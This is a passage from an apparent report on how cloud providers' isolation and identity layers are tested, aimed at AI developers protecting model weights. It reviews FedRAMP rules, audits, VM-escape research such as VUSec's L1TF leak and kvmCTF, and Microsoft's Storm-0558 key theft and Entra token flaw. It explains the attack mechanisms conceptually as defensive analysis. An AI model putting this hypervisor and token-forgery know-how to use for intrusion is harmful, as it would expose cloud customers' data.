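An assessment can also miss something that isn't in the provider's paperwork. Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, and ProPublica found that Microsoft had not told the Pentagon. Kratos, the assessor, told ProPublica that its work determines whether security controls "are documented accurately". Microsoft said it had shown Kratos how it supervised these engineers, and it has since stopped using them for Pentagon work. A developer worried about infiltrators would want to know who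 can reach its servers, and finding that out doesn't require a penetration test.

### The 2025 and 2026 reforms

In 2025 FedRAMP began to replace this system with 20x. Under 20x, providers use automated, regularly updated evidence to show that their protections work, instead of describing them at length in documents. FedRAMP announced in *Propelling Change* (June 2026) that 20x was no longer a pilot. Providers can still apply under Rev5 until 11 June 2027.

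FedRAMP has loosened Rev5 as well. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced that the programme was removing nearly all its own instructions for meeting the government's standard controls. It argued that a minimum soon becomes a maximum, because providers required to do something every 30 days aim for 30 days, even when their commercial service does it daily. Under FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, the provider now decides how often to conduct penetration tests and on which systems. The June notice doesn't mention the six attack paths, so providers can keep using them, but apparently nothing still requires them to.

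FedRAMP's argument is reasonable for tasks like scanning, which a good provider may already do every day. It is weaker for test attacks from a tenant into the management systems. These are expensive and could embarrass the provider, so a provider that chooses its own targets might well choose easier ones.

The larger clouds still face some requirements. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) sorts approvals into four classes, from A to D. For Classes C and D under Rev5, the yearly assessment must cover the controls on independent penetration testing and red-team exercises. AWS, Microsoft and Google all have services approved at the old High level, which has become Class D. *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate, notes that the 20x application routes opened in 2026 don't include Class D, so the three clouds can't yet leave Rev5 for 20x at this level. Existing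 approvals come under the new rules at their first assessment completed after 1 January 2027.

Under 20x, it is less clear whether providers must test their systems by attacking them. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) tells providers to look for weaknesses using "appropriate techniques such as" scanning, bug bounties and penetration testing. The rule becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March. Elevate's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing* treats penetration testing as still compulsory, with the scope left to the provider. This reading has some support, because in October FedRAMP linked the rule to the older controls on penetration tests and red teams. Read literally, though, the rule gives penetration testing only as an example. Each year, assessors under 20x must check the goals in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026). The goals on identity,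 network design, logging and incident response do not mention penetration tests or red teams.

The reform also has advantages. Assessors must examine how the protections work in practice, including the code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents or screenshots alone. FedRAMP also tells them to interview the provider's engineers and independently check their explanations. Under the new detection rules, Class D providers should check samples of their machines every day and, within 12 hours, reduce the danger from the worst flaws reachable from the internet. This should hinder the many attackers who depend on known flaws. It will help less against a state that has found a new flaw in a hypervisor, because automated checks mostly look for known ones.

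Agencies will probably read less about each test. FedRAMP no longer requires a separate assessment report. Instead, the assessor writes summaries for the provider to include in its own documents, then checks that the provider hasn't changed their meaning. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), providers should add "high-level overviews" of their penetration tests to regular reports. Providers must tell agencies enough to judge the risk without irresponsibly revealing details that would help an attacker, although FedRAMP can demand those details. The rules are meant to benefit federal agencies, so an AI developer would probably have to negotiate with the provider for the same information.

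GovRAMP, a similar programme for state and local governments, still included both tenant paths in its March 2026 testing guide. A provider that wants GovRAMP's approval may therefore have to commission those attacks anyway.

### NCC Group's review of Nitro

FedRAMP's tests attack live systems, but their reports stay private. The best-known outside review of a provider layer, NCC Group's architecture review of Nitro, is public but was not meant to attack anything. AWS commissioned it in the last quarter of 2022. According to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), the review focused on particular claims AWS makes about the security of Nitro's programming interfaces.

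AWS announced that NCC Group had affirmed its claims, including that AWS employees cannot log in to Nitro servers. It quoted the finding that "as a matter of design" there were no gaps that would undermine these claims.

A design review is decent evidence that a system has no login mechanism, because the design should show whether one exists. A team of attackers failing to log in would be weaker evidence. A design review is much less useful for showing that nobody can escape from a virtual machine. Escapes usually exploit mistakes in the code, such as a missing check on the size of a piece of data, and the code can contain many such mistakes even if the design is flawless.

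The review is also getting old. AWS has released new servers and accelerators since 2022 but still cites this review, which suggests that it has not published a newer one of the same kind.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 can show

When business customers ask a provider about security, they commonly receive a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. AWS, Microsoft and Google have both. Each comes from an outside auditor that the provider chooses and pays.

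A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, based on criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and the controls it has chosen to meet the criteria. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether those controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

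Suppose a provider says it removes departing data-centre staff's access within a day. The auditor might pick 25 people who left during the year and compare the date each person left with the date they lost access. If four of them kept access for a month, the auditor should include that in the report. This is useful to a developer because a former employee's forgotten account is a plausible way to reach the developer's weights. But the auditor doesn't try to use such an account, and would not normally look for ways to create a new one.

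The criteria mention penetration testing as one way for a company to check its own controls, but they don't require it. If the provider lists a yearly penetration test among its controls, the auditor can confirm that the test took place and that someone followed up on the findings. The auditor doesn't repeat the test or judge whether a more skilled team would have got further.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must assess its risks, decide how to deal with them, assign responsibility and review the results. The certificate lasts three years, and auditors return every year. It shows that the company runs an orderly security programme, which is useful to know when a smaller host has no track record. It does not show that anyone has tested the systems by attacking them, and two certified companies can differ greatly in how hard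 they are to break into.

The two documents also differ in how much information they give the customer. The ISO certificate is usually public but includes little beyond which parts of the company it covers. A SOC 2 report can run to more than a hundred pages and lists the auditor's tests and any failures, but providers generally release it only under a confidentiality agreement. A developer should read any failures the report lists. A clean report means that the provider followed its own procedures in the samples the auditor checked, but it does not show that a state could not steal the weights.

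### The providers' own red teams

The providers' own staff probably run the most serious tests of the provider layers. They know the systems, can read the source code and don't have to stop when a contract ends. Their employer can also let them do things it forbids outsiders to do, such as deceiving its employees.

Microsoft's 2014 white paper *Microsoft Enterprise Cloud Red Teaming* describes a full-time team that attacks the live infrastructure of the company's cloud services without warning the engineers who run it. The team copies the methods of real attackers but avoids customers' data. A second group tries to detect and remove the team, and Microsoft measures how long each side takes. Microsoft does not publish those times, although a developer would learn more from them than from most certificates.

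*Hacking Google*, a documentary series Google released in 2022, describes an exercise in which the company's red team sent employees USB plasma globes that appeared to be gifts. The globes compromised the computers they were plugged into, and from there the team reached the design documents for Google Glass, the company's smart glasses. A thief of model weights might also try to reach secret files through employees. The attack succeeded even though Google had an excellent security team, but it took place more than a decade ago, and Google has had time to fix the weaknesses it exposed.

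AWS publishes less about this work. It says in its compliance documents that its security team regularly scans the internet-facing parts of its services and that independent firms also carry out assessments. AWS may still test as much as its competitors do, since a company can run a red team without disclosing it.

An internal red team works for the company it attacks, so managers can declare a fragile system off limits or put off an expensive repair without anyone outside knowing. Providers still have a strong reason to take the work seriously, because a publicly known escape from a virtual machine would frighten their customers.

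A customer as large as Anthropic could ask its providers for better evidence than a summary. It could ask each one when a team last tried to escape from a virtual machine on the type of server Anthropic rents, how long the team had, and whether the provider's defenders noticed. The answers would help an attacker very little.

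## Researchers who tested the hypervisor

The hypervisor is probably the provider layer that outsiders have attacked most. AWS and Google Cloud both build theirs on KVM, an open-source hypervisor that comes with Linux, so anyone can read the public version and attack a copy on their own computer. In 2025 VUSec, a security research group at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, got permission from both companies to attack their live servers. On Google Cloud, the researchers stole a secret key from another virtual machine. On AWS, the same attack could read some of the hypervisor's memory but not other virtual machines' data.

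### Two old flaws combined

The attack depends on flaws in the processor. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. It discards the results if the prediction was wrong, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker can sometimes recover secrets from those traces. Researchers have known about such flaws, including Spectre, since 2018.

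L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) is a vulnerability in older Intel processors that lets a virtual machine read whatever is in the cache of the processor core it is running on, even if the data belongs to someone else. A complete software fix would slow servers down badly, so providers instead try to keep other people's secrets out of the cache by clearing it at certain moments and not letting two customers use the same core at once.

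The hypervisor may still share a core with a customer's virtual machine. This is normally harmless, because the hypervisor is mostly handling that customer's own data at the time. But hypervisors contain a lot of code that checks whether an item is on a list and then looks it up. An attacker can sometimes make the processor do the lookup before the check has finished and fetch data from elsewhere in the server's memory. The processor then discards the data, so this "half-Spectre" flaw reveals nothing by itself, but the data is briefly in the cache, where L1TF can read it.

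Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues argue in *Rain*, their paper on the attack, that the industry had made each flaw harmless on its own without removing its cause. Linux developers knew that the hypervisor's data was briefly exposed in this way but doubted that anyone could exploit the exposure in practice.

### Permission and isolation

AWS and Google both made an exception to their testing rules for VUSec. Both companies gave the researchers explicit permission and free access to their clouds, according to Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues' *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (2025). CyberScoop reported in *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* that Amazon also sponsored part of the work. The researchers told each company in advance which machines they would attack and when.

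The researchers rented dedicated hosts, physical servers with no other customers on them, from the regular fleets of AWS (type C5) and Google (type N1). They put their own "victim" virtual machines next to the attacking one, so they could steal only their own data.

AWS and Google confirmed that their dedicated hosts and shared servers use the same hardware and software and differ only in which virtual machines they accept. An attack on a dedicated host is therefore relevant to customers on shared servers too.

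Neither company provided inside information. The researchers used ordinary customer accounts and didn't know which version of the hypervisor was running or what defences it had. They developed the attack on their own server, then worked out how each provider's version differed by reading its memory through the leak. A state that had recruited an engineer or stolen the source code could skip much of that work.

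### What leaked, and why AWS did better

Each victim ran a common web server with its default settings. The researchers wanted the server's private key, which would let a thief impersonate the website.

| | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the leak | About 1 byte per second | About 1 byte per second |
| Bytes read correctly at that speed | About 50% | About 95% |
| Data belonging to the hypervisor | Leaked | Leaked |
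| Data inside another virtual machine | Leaked, including the private key | Not leaked |
| Provider's monitoring noticed | No | No |

On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 runs recovered the whole key. The successful runs took 14.2 hours on average, but the time varied widely because the first step, searching the server's memory, could take from half an hour to three days. Reading the key took less than half an hour. The researchers then added virtual machines that kept the server's memory, disks and network busy, as other customers might. The attack worked in all ten runs under this load and took about as long.

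The leak was less accurate on Google's cloud because of a defence that Google has not made public. However, the researchers' program could check its results as it went and try again.

AWS had a better defence. The attack makes the hypervisor fetch data, and AWS had removed customers' memory from the range of addresses its hypervisor can normally use. On Google's servers, as in standard Linux, the hypervisor could address all of the machine's memory. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a policy of designing against whole classes of flaws even when nobody knows a practical way to exploit them, and that policy helped against this attack.

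AWS announced that the attack did not put customers' data at risk on Nitro servers, and the evidence supports this, with some reservations. The researchers could still see that other virtual machines were running on the server. They also found some of the hypervisor's records about a victim in a second region of memory after not finding them in the first. AWS did not tell them exactly what it removes, and they did not check every place where customers' data might remain. Even data that isn't sensitive could help an attacker exploit a second flaw in the hypervisor.

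The researchers reported the attack in May 2025 and made it public in August. They wrote a patch for the piece of Linux code they had exploited, and both companies installed it. That patch alone would give little protection, because the same pattern is extremely common in code. In 2020 Google had tried to remove every example it could find from KVM, but the researchers found another. On the affected processors, Google therefore also introduced a broader defence, which keeps sensitive memory out of the hypervisor's reach except when the hypervisor needs it. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000, the most its cloud bounty programme had awarded.

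Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during several months of work, although both companies knew the researchers were there. Google has monitored for some L1TF attacks since 2018. A provider's statement that it has seen no sign of such an attack therefore gives a developer only weak evidence that none has happened.

Google did worse than AWS in the study, but that doesn't show it is less secure than the providers VUSec didn't attack. Hertogh and colleagues argue that companies with closed security policies put their users at more risk than Google and AWS do. VUSec notified other cloud providers about the flaw but demonstrated the live attack only on the two that had agreed to it.

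### Could this attack steal model weights?

VUSec's attack does not directly threaten model weights. At one byte per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take more than 60,000 years. The weights of a model in use are also mostly in the accelerators' own memory, which VUSec did not attack.

Stealing a credential is more realistic. Servers often keep keys in memory that let them request files from storage, and a 32-byte key would take perhaps a minute to read once the attacker had found it. The attacker could then request the weights from the storage service while posing as the developer. Unlike the leak itself, that request should appear in the developer's logs.

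The attacker also needs a virtual machine on the same physical server as the victim. AI developers usually have their accelerator servers to themselves, and most of those servers presumably have processors too new to be vulnerable to L1TF. The risk is greater for the smaller machines around the cluster, such as those that build software or manage logins, because they may share hardware with other customers and may hold credentials just as useful to an attacker.

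These limits apply to L1TF, but researchers keep finding related flaws, including one in AMD processors in 2025. Hertogh and colleagues think many of the same techniques would work on these flaws.

### Could an AI developer arrange the same test?

The VUSec study shows that AWS and Google will let outsiders attack a live hypervisor under agreed conditions. A developer that spends as much with them as Anthropic does should be able to get terms at least as good as a university group's.

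The developer already has the main safety measure, because it rents whole servers. It could ask the provider for a few spare machines of the type that runs its models, load them with random numbers instead of weights, and hire specialists to attack them. The provider would need to confirm in writing that the spare machines had the same hardware, firmware and software as the ones in use, because otherwise a failed attack would be little evidence that the machines in use were secure.

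But the developer might have to ask for more than VUSec did, because VUSec's attack only reads memory. An attack that takes control of the hypervisor changes the server's memory, could crash the server or leave something behind on it, and might open a way into the provider's internal network. The provider could reasonably insist on disconnecting the test machines from that network, then wiping and checking them before anyone else used them. This would make the test safer but less realistic, since testers could no longer find out whether an intruder could move from the server to the control plane.

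The advance notice might also have to change. VUSec told the companies where and when it would attack, which is fine for testing whether a leak is possible. A developer that also wants to know whether the provider's defenders would notice a thief should arrange the test with a few senior managers and not tell the monitoring team.

Skill may be a bigger obstacle than permission. VUSec's seven authors include specialists in this kind of flaw, and the work on live clouds took them months. But a developer could learn something useful without finding a new flaw, by asking VUSec or a similar group to adapt known attacks to the developer's type of server and test how far those attacks get. VUSec has published its code, and AWS and Google have used it to reproduce the attack.

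A customer can also make the hypervisor testable by running its own. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, does this for Sandbox, a service that runs code its customers don't trust, including code written by AI agents. According to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), Vercel rents bare-metal servers from AWS and divides them up with Firecracker, a program that runs small virtual machines on KVM. In August 2026, Vercel offered a total of $1 million to researchers who could break out of Sandbox. An AI developer could do the same on bare-metal accelerator servers, which would make the hypervisor part of its own tenancy. It would also have to patch the hypervisor itself and give up protections that AWS built into its own version. The hardware and firmware underneath would still belong to AWS.

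### Prizes for escaping a virtual machine

In June 2024, Google launched kvmCTF, a standing offer of rewards for attacks on KVM. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) explains how it works. Researchers book a time slot on a laboratory server that runs a single virtual machine and try to attack the server from inside that machine. They must use a KVM flaw that nobody has made public. If they succeed, they can read a hidden code (a "flag") that proves it.

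Through kvmCTF, Google pays $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for writing anywhere in the server's memory and $50,000 for reading anywhere in it. Smaller awards go down to $10,000. In a separate programme, VUSec earned about three times kvmCTF's award for reading memory, for an attack that worked on the live cloud.

Under Google's rules, researchers give it the details of a flaw only after Linux has released a patch, so Google learns them at the same time as everyone else. This is fair to other users of KVM, but Google may know from a captured flag that its hypervisor has a flaw without knowing where the flaw is.

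The best-known kvmCTF result so far came in July 2026 from Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher who won with a flaw he named Januscape. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw had been in KVM for about 16 years. It could make KVM treat one kind of internal record about a virtual machine's memory as another. Kim's public demonstration only crashes the server, but he says an unreleased version takes full control of it. The award was $250,000, according to the headline of *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*.

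The attack works only if the provider offers nested virtualisation, which lets customers run virtual machines inside their virtual machines. Google offers it, and acknowledged in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) on 6 July that the flaw potentially exposed any virtual machine on an Intel server supporting the feature, including those of customers who did not use it. Google was patching its servers worldwide without restarting them and had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The fix had been in Linux's public code since 19 June, so a skilled attacker watching that code had up to 17 days to work out the flaw before Google announced that it was patching.

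Kim's second KVM flaw followed within weeks. By 7 August Google had patched its servers against that one too, again without seeing any attacks. The lack of observed attacks is better evidence that none occurred than it would be for VUSec's leak, because a failed attempt to exploit a flaw like Januscape usually crashes the server, and a provider should notice repeated crashes. In *Zapscape*, his page on the second flaw, Kim predicts that more KVM flaws will appear and advises operators to prepare for regular patching.

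Researchers can also win prizes at contests such as ZeroDay.Cloud, which the cloud security firm Wiz organised in London in December 2025 with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft as partners. SecurityWeek put the total prize money at $4.5 million across six categories. Wiz's *Introducing zeroday.cloud* lists three targets under containers and virtualisation: Docker and containerd, which run containers, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Contestants had to demonstrate a complete escape live on stage. The targets were open-source programs that clouds use, as Black Hat's *Contests* (2025) makes clear, and not the partners' live systems. A winning entry could therefore help all three companies fix shared code without anyone attacking their clouds.

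The Zero Day Initiative runs Pwn2Own, an older contest that explicitly includes hypervisors as targets. For the Berlin event in May 2026, it offered $50,000 for an escape from KVM, $150,000 for VMware's ESXi and $250,000 for the desktop version of Microsoft's Hyper-V.

| Invitation | What researchers attack | Top prize for an escape | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| kvmCTF | KVM | $250,000 | Google's laboratory server |
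| ZeroDay.Cloud, 2025 | Docker, containerd, Linux kernel | Part of a $4.5 million pool | On stage |
| Pwn2Own Berlin, 2026 | KVM, ESXi, Hyper-V | $250,000, for Hyper-V | At the contest |
| Vercel Sandbox, 2026 | Vercel's virtual machines on AWS servers | $50,000 | Vercel's live service |

Vercel's challenge produced one critical finding. Yibelo says in *PwnEscape* that the security company pwn.ai found the flaw within three days using its automated research system, Omega-Pwn. The flaw was in the part of Linux that handles network traffic, not in KVM. Firerun cites a report that Vercel paid $50,000 for the finding.

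### Laboratory code and live servers

Most of these invitations concern published code on a laboratory machine, where researchers can see exactly what went wrong after each crash and don't need a contract. Their findings often apply to the live cloud too. Both of Kim's flaws reached Google's production servers, and the code that VUSec exploited in public KVM was also in the hypervisors of AWS and Google.

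But providers change the code they run, and outsiders can't see how. The best example is VUSec's attack, which the researchers tried in all three settings. It stole the key on their own server and on Google Cloud, but not on AWS. Someone who tested only the public version would have wrongly predicted that AWS customers' data would leak too. A provider could also add a feature with a flaw that doesn't exist in public KVM, and kvmCTF entries couldn't find it.

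The flaw from Vercel's challenge also had different results in the two settings. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), researchers used it to read the server's memory in Vercel's live service, but they ran their own code on the server only in laboratory tests. Live servers may still have been vulnerable to a full takeover. Kim says his second exploit runs in an emulator and would need changes to match a provider's own build of Linux, but that making them is "not a difficult task". A state with months to work on the changes would probably succeed.

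A laboratory also has no defenders, so Kim's entry could show that KVM had a vulnerability but not whether a provider's monitoring would notice someone exploiting one. Only a test on live servers, like VUSec's, could show that.

The gap between public and live code matters most for AWS, which has no public bounty and whose hypervisor differs considerably from standard KVM. AWS is trying to make up for some of this with formal verification, which means proving that code does what its specification requires. Saidi describes this work in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. A sound proof can rule out mistakes that testers might miss for 16 years. But proofs about software generally assume that the processor works as its manual describes, and L1TF exists because some Intel processors did not work that way.

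## The identity system: a flaw found by a researcher and a key stolen by a state

An intruder who can pose as a customer's administrator does not need to escape from a virtual machine. The provider's identity service controls who can access each tenancy, so one mistake there can expose many customers. Microsoft's identity systems have had two serious failures of this kind in recent years. In 2023 a group with ties to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. In 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a flaw that could have given an attacker control of almost any business customer's tenancy. Neither case involved model weights, but they allow a rare comparison between a tester who followed the rules and a state that attacked the same layer.

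### Tokens and the checks they need

Entra ID, formerly called Azure Active Directory, is Microsoft's identity service for organisations. It controls access to Azure, Microsoft's email and office services, and any outside applications a customer connects to it.

When someone logs in, the identity service issues a token, a short digital pass that records the person's identity, their tenancy and the service the pass is for. It signs the token with a secret key. Other services can verify the signature with a matching public key, but only a holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature.

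A token with a valid signature may still be meant for a different tenancy or come from the wrong issuer, so the service that receives it must also check its tenancy and issuer. In both cases, a Microsoft service left out one of these checks.

### The flaw Mollema found

Microsoft's services sometimes need to act for a user, such as when the email service has to look something up in the customer's directory. For this purpose Microsoft used internal passes called Actor tokens, which it had not documented publicly. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* explains that a service holding one could impersonate any user in the tenancy for 24 hours. Nobody could revoke the token during that time, the customer's login restrictions didn't apply to it, and Microsoft kept no log of issuing it.

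A token this powerful should at least have worked only in the tenancy for which Microsoft issued it, but an old interface for managing Entra ID didn't check that. Someone who obtained a token in their own tenancy could therefore impersonate any user in another, including a global administrator, who controls everything in it.

Mollema discovered this while preparing conference talks about these tokens. In one experiment, Mollema used a token from one test tenancy to request data from another. Mollema expected a refusal, but the only error was that the user did not exist there. When Mollema named a user who did exist, the interface returned the data. Mollema got the same result in a few other test tenancies and could also impersonate a global administrator.

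Mollema tested the steps only in tenancies where testing was permitted and read nobody else's data. The evidence is still strong, because all customers shared the same live interface and there was no obvious reason it would work differently on a stranger's tenancy. The likely exception was Microsoft's national clouds, which are separate versions of its cloud that sign tokens with their own keys. Mollema also estimated that an attacker could have followed the links created when organisations invite each other's staff as guests and, within minutes, collected the information needed to take over most of the world's tenancies. This estimate is untested, because testing it would have meant breaking into other people's tenancies.

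Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025. Microsoft asked for a halt to further testing the next day and installed a fix worldwide on 17 July. In August it also stopped customers from obtaining such tokens for the old interface. On 4 September it published a notice, which The Stack described as "bare-bones", under the reference number CVE-2025-55241.

Microsoft told Mollema that its internal records showed no abuse. This is some reassurance, but it is hard to know how much. An intruder who only read a customer's directory would have left no trace that the customer could see. Changes usually did leave a trace, and Mollema published a search that customers could run to find it. Microsoft's own records may have been better, but Mollema does not explain how Microsoft searched them or how far back they went.

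Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the flaw had survived Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, a security programme that began in November 2023. By April 2025, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the programme for 11 months. This shows that a huge internal effort can miss something that one outsider finds by changing a single value. It doesn't prove that Microsoft's testers were careless, because the programme covered far more than Entra ID.

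### The stolen key

The 2023 intruders had a harder job because they needed a signing key. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up to study major cyber incidents, interviewed Microsoft, its main competitors and several of the victims.

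Microsoft called the intruders Storm-0558 and now tracks them as Antique Typhoon. The group had been active since about 2000, and investigators link it to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than twenty other companies. In May and June 2023 it got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

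According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group could have opened essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Microsoft thinks the group chose few targets to reduce the risk of detection.

The key dated from 2016 and belonged to the system for personal accounts such as Hotmail. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. The company used to replace these keys by hand, but it stopped replacing them altogether after a replacement caused a major outage in 2021. It had no alarm to warn that an old key was still in use.

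Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why a key meant only for personal accounts opened an organisation's mailboxes. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both kinds of account in one place. It gave developers code that verified a token's signature but did not check whether the key was for the right kind of account. When the email team adopted the new arrangement in 2022, it assumed this code made all the necessary checks.

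### Who noticed, and what nobody knows

The State Department noticed the intrusion first. Its security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an unfamiliar application read a mailbox. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated this alert and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

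Microsoft initially suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realise that someone was forging tokens with its key. After revoking the key, it could identify the victims with some confidence, because its own systems no longer used that key and any token signed with it had to be forged. The Commerce Department, which lacked the expensive licence, had to rely on Microsoft for evidence of what the intruders had done earlier.

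Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including a rogue employee and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Engineers had supposedly moved the dump to the ordinary corporate network, where the group later compromised an engineer's account. But Microsoft had never found a dump containing the key. It realised its mistake soon after the announcement but did not correct it publicly until March 2024.

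In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a telecoms software company, and gave an Affirmed engineer access to Microsoft's corporate network from a device that the group had already compromised. The group used the engineer's account to enter the network in 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems and the management of Azure. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the stolen key but has no direct evidence. If it is right, the intruders started inside the provider's corporate network, which is roughly the position that FedRAMP in 2022 stopped requiring testers to simulate.

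### The missing controls

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and listed several controls that would have prevented it, limited it or made it easier to detect.

| Control | What Microsoft had | What the control would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, automatic replacement of keys | Manual replacement for personal accounts, then none | Made the 2016 key useless by 2023 |
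| A record of every token issued | No such check on these tokens | Rejected tokens that Microsoft had not issued |
| Separate keys for separate customers | One key for all personal accounts and, through the flaw, organisations too | Limited how many customers one stolen key could expose |
| The same checking code in every service | Several different versions | Made a missing check less likely |
| Hidden features in genuine tokens | No alarm for tokens that lacked them | Given defenders a chance to spot forgeries |
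| Isolated storage for keys | Too little protection for this key | Made the key harder to steal |

At least one large cloud provider was already using each of these controls. Google recorded tokens in a database wherever possible so that it could recognise the ones it had issued. AWS derived narrowly limited keys and signed each request separately, so a stolen signature could only repeat the same action. Oracle gave every customer its own pair of keys. These descriptions come from the companies' briefings to the Board, which didn't test the claims by attacking the companies' systems.

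Some of Microsoft's failures would have been easy to find without an attack. An auditor who asked for the age of every active signing key would have found one from 2016. But the Board found that the government's security requirements, including FedRAMP's, did not consistently include sound management of keys and tokens. It recommended that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, ask the large providers every year which of the controls they used and publish the answers. Those answers would help an AI developer choose a host.

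### Later repairs and later flaws

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company has since moved these keys into dedicated security hardware and added further protections after its red team studied the system. It also moved the signing service for personal accounts to confidential computing, and by November 2025 it had done the same with about 95% of the virtual machines that sign tokens for Entra ID. The 2025 report still refers to methods "we suspect the actor used", which implies that Microsoft had not confirmed how the key was stolen. The summary of Microsoft's July 2026 progress report doesn't mention the theft.

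That summary, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), describes a team of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, identity settings, network and running state together, looking for small weaknesses that an attacker could combine. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the agents' findings. This approach is promising for finding failures like the one in 2023, when an old key and a missing check were much worse together than either was alone. The confirmation rate shows that the agents raise few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many weaknesses they miss.

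Microsoft's own staff do find serious flaws in this layer. In August 2026 the company disclosed a flaw in Entra ID with the highest possible severity score. Markovic (2026), in *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)*, credits Microsoft engineer Robert Fitzpatrick with the discovery and explains that an attacker could have run code in the identity service without logging in. Microsoft's notice initially listed the flaw as exploited. Jones (2026), in *Microsoft discloses maximum severity flaw in Entra ID*, reports that the company then changed this to "not exploited" without immediately explaining why. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and customers had nothing to do, so a few years ago they might never have heard about it. The Board had urged providers to disclose flaws even when customers don't need to act.

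Attackers have exploited at least one flaw since then. In November 2026, Markovic's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* described intruders reading customers' technical contact addresses and configuration data through a monitoring service connected to Entra ID. This access is far less serious than reading customers' mail, although contact details are useful for phishing.

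### What a tester could have covered

Microsoft encourages tests like Mollema's, in which the tester tries to cross from one of their own tenancies into another. The requirement to stop once a flaw is proven did little harm here. The proof was enough to get the flaw fixed, and going further would have meant entering strangers' tenancies. Mollema couldn't find out how quickly an attack would have spread or whether Microsoft would have noticed it, but Microsoft didn't need either answer to fix the flaw.

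The 2023 intrusion is harder to reproduce within the rules, because much of it happened in systems that no customer is allowed to touch. The table applies Microsoft's current rules to each step. The first two steps come from the 2021 break-in, which may or may not be how the attackers got the key.

| Step | Could an outside tester try it? | Who could test it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the corporate network through an engineer's device | No | Microsoft's red team, or a firm it hires |
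| Search internal documents for details of the identity systems | No | The same |
| Steal a signing key | No | The same, with a decoy key |
| Find a service that accepts the wrong kind of token | Yes, with the tester's own accounts, but difficult without the key | A tester working with Microsoft |
| Forge a token for a mailbox | No, because the key belongs to Microsoft | Microsoft could sign one for a dummy mailbox |
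| Read other organisations' mail | No | Nobody needs to; dummy mailboxes would do |
| Download mail in bulk without setting off the customer's alarms | Yes, in the tester's own tenancy | Any customer |

The fourth step was the best opportunity for an outsider. The intruders may have discovered by trial and error that the wrong kind of key worked, and Microsoft believes they practised bypassing its safeguards in test tenancies, much as Mollema did. But they could forge any token they liked, while a tester would have had only genuine ones. The tester could have sent a token from a personal account to an organisation's mailbox and studied the refusal. This might have worked with luck, since Mollema's discovery began with an odd error message.

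Microsoft could have tested for the flaw directly, without relying on luck, by signing a few test tokens with the wrong key and letting testers try them on every service. The testers would never have held the key, and no customer's data would have been at risk. Testers can assume a thief already has the key, so they don't need to know how the thief might get it.

CISA tried something similar after the intrusion. It couldn't forge tokens without the key, so it used genuine ones in a test tenancy to copy what the intruders did next. Evidence from the intruders' own tools later confirmed that the imitation was accurate. CISA learned that reading mail this way always created entries in the log that the State Department had used, so other customers with that log could detect a repeat. Microsoft noticed CISA's test while it was happening.

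Microsoft's rules still bar customers from testing whether access to an engineer's laptop could lead to a key, so customers have to trust Microsoft to run that test and report the result candidly. They have reason to ask for evidence because Microsoft was silent about the crash dump for six months.

### What the same access could reach at an AI developer

Storm-0558 used the key to read email, and Microsoft is confident that the group used it for nothing else. A developer's mail might contain passwords, network plans or the names of the people who can approve a transfer of weights, but probably not the weights themselves. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the key could also have opened some other applications that accepted its signature, but didn't report that the key could open Azure's storage service.

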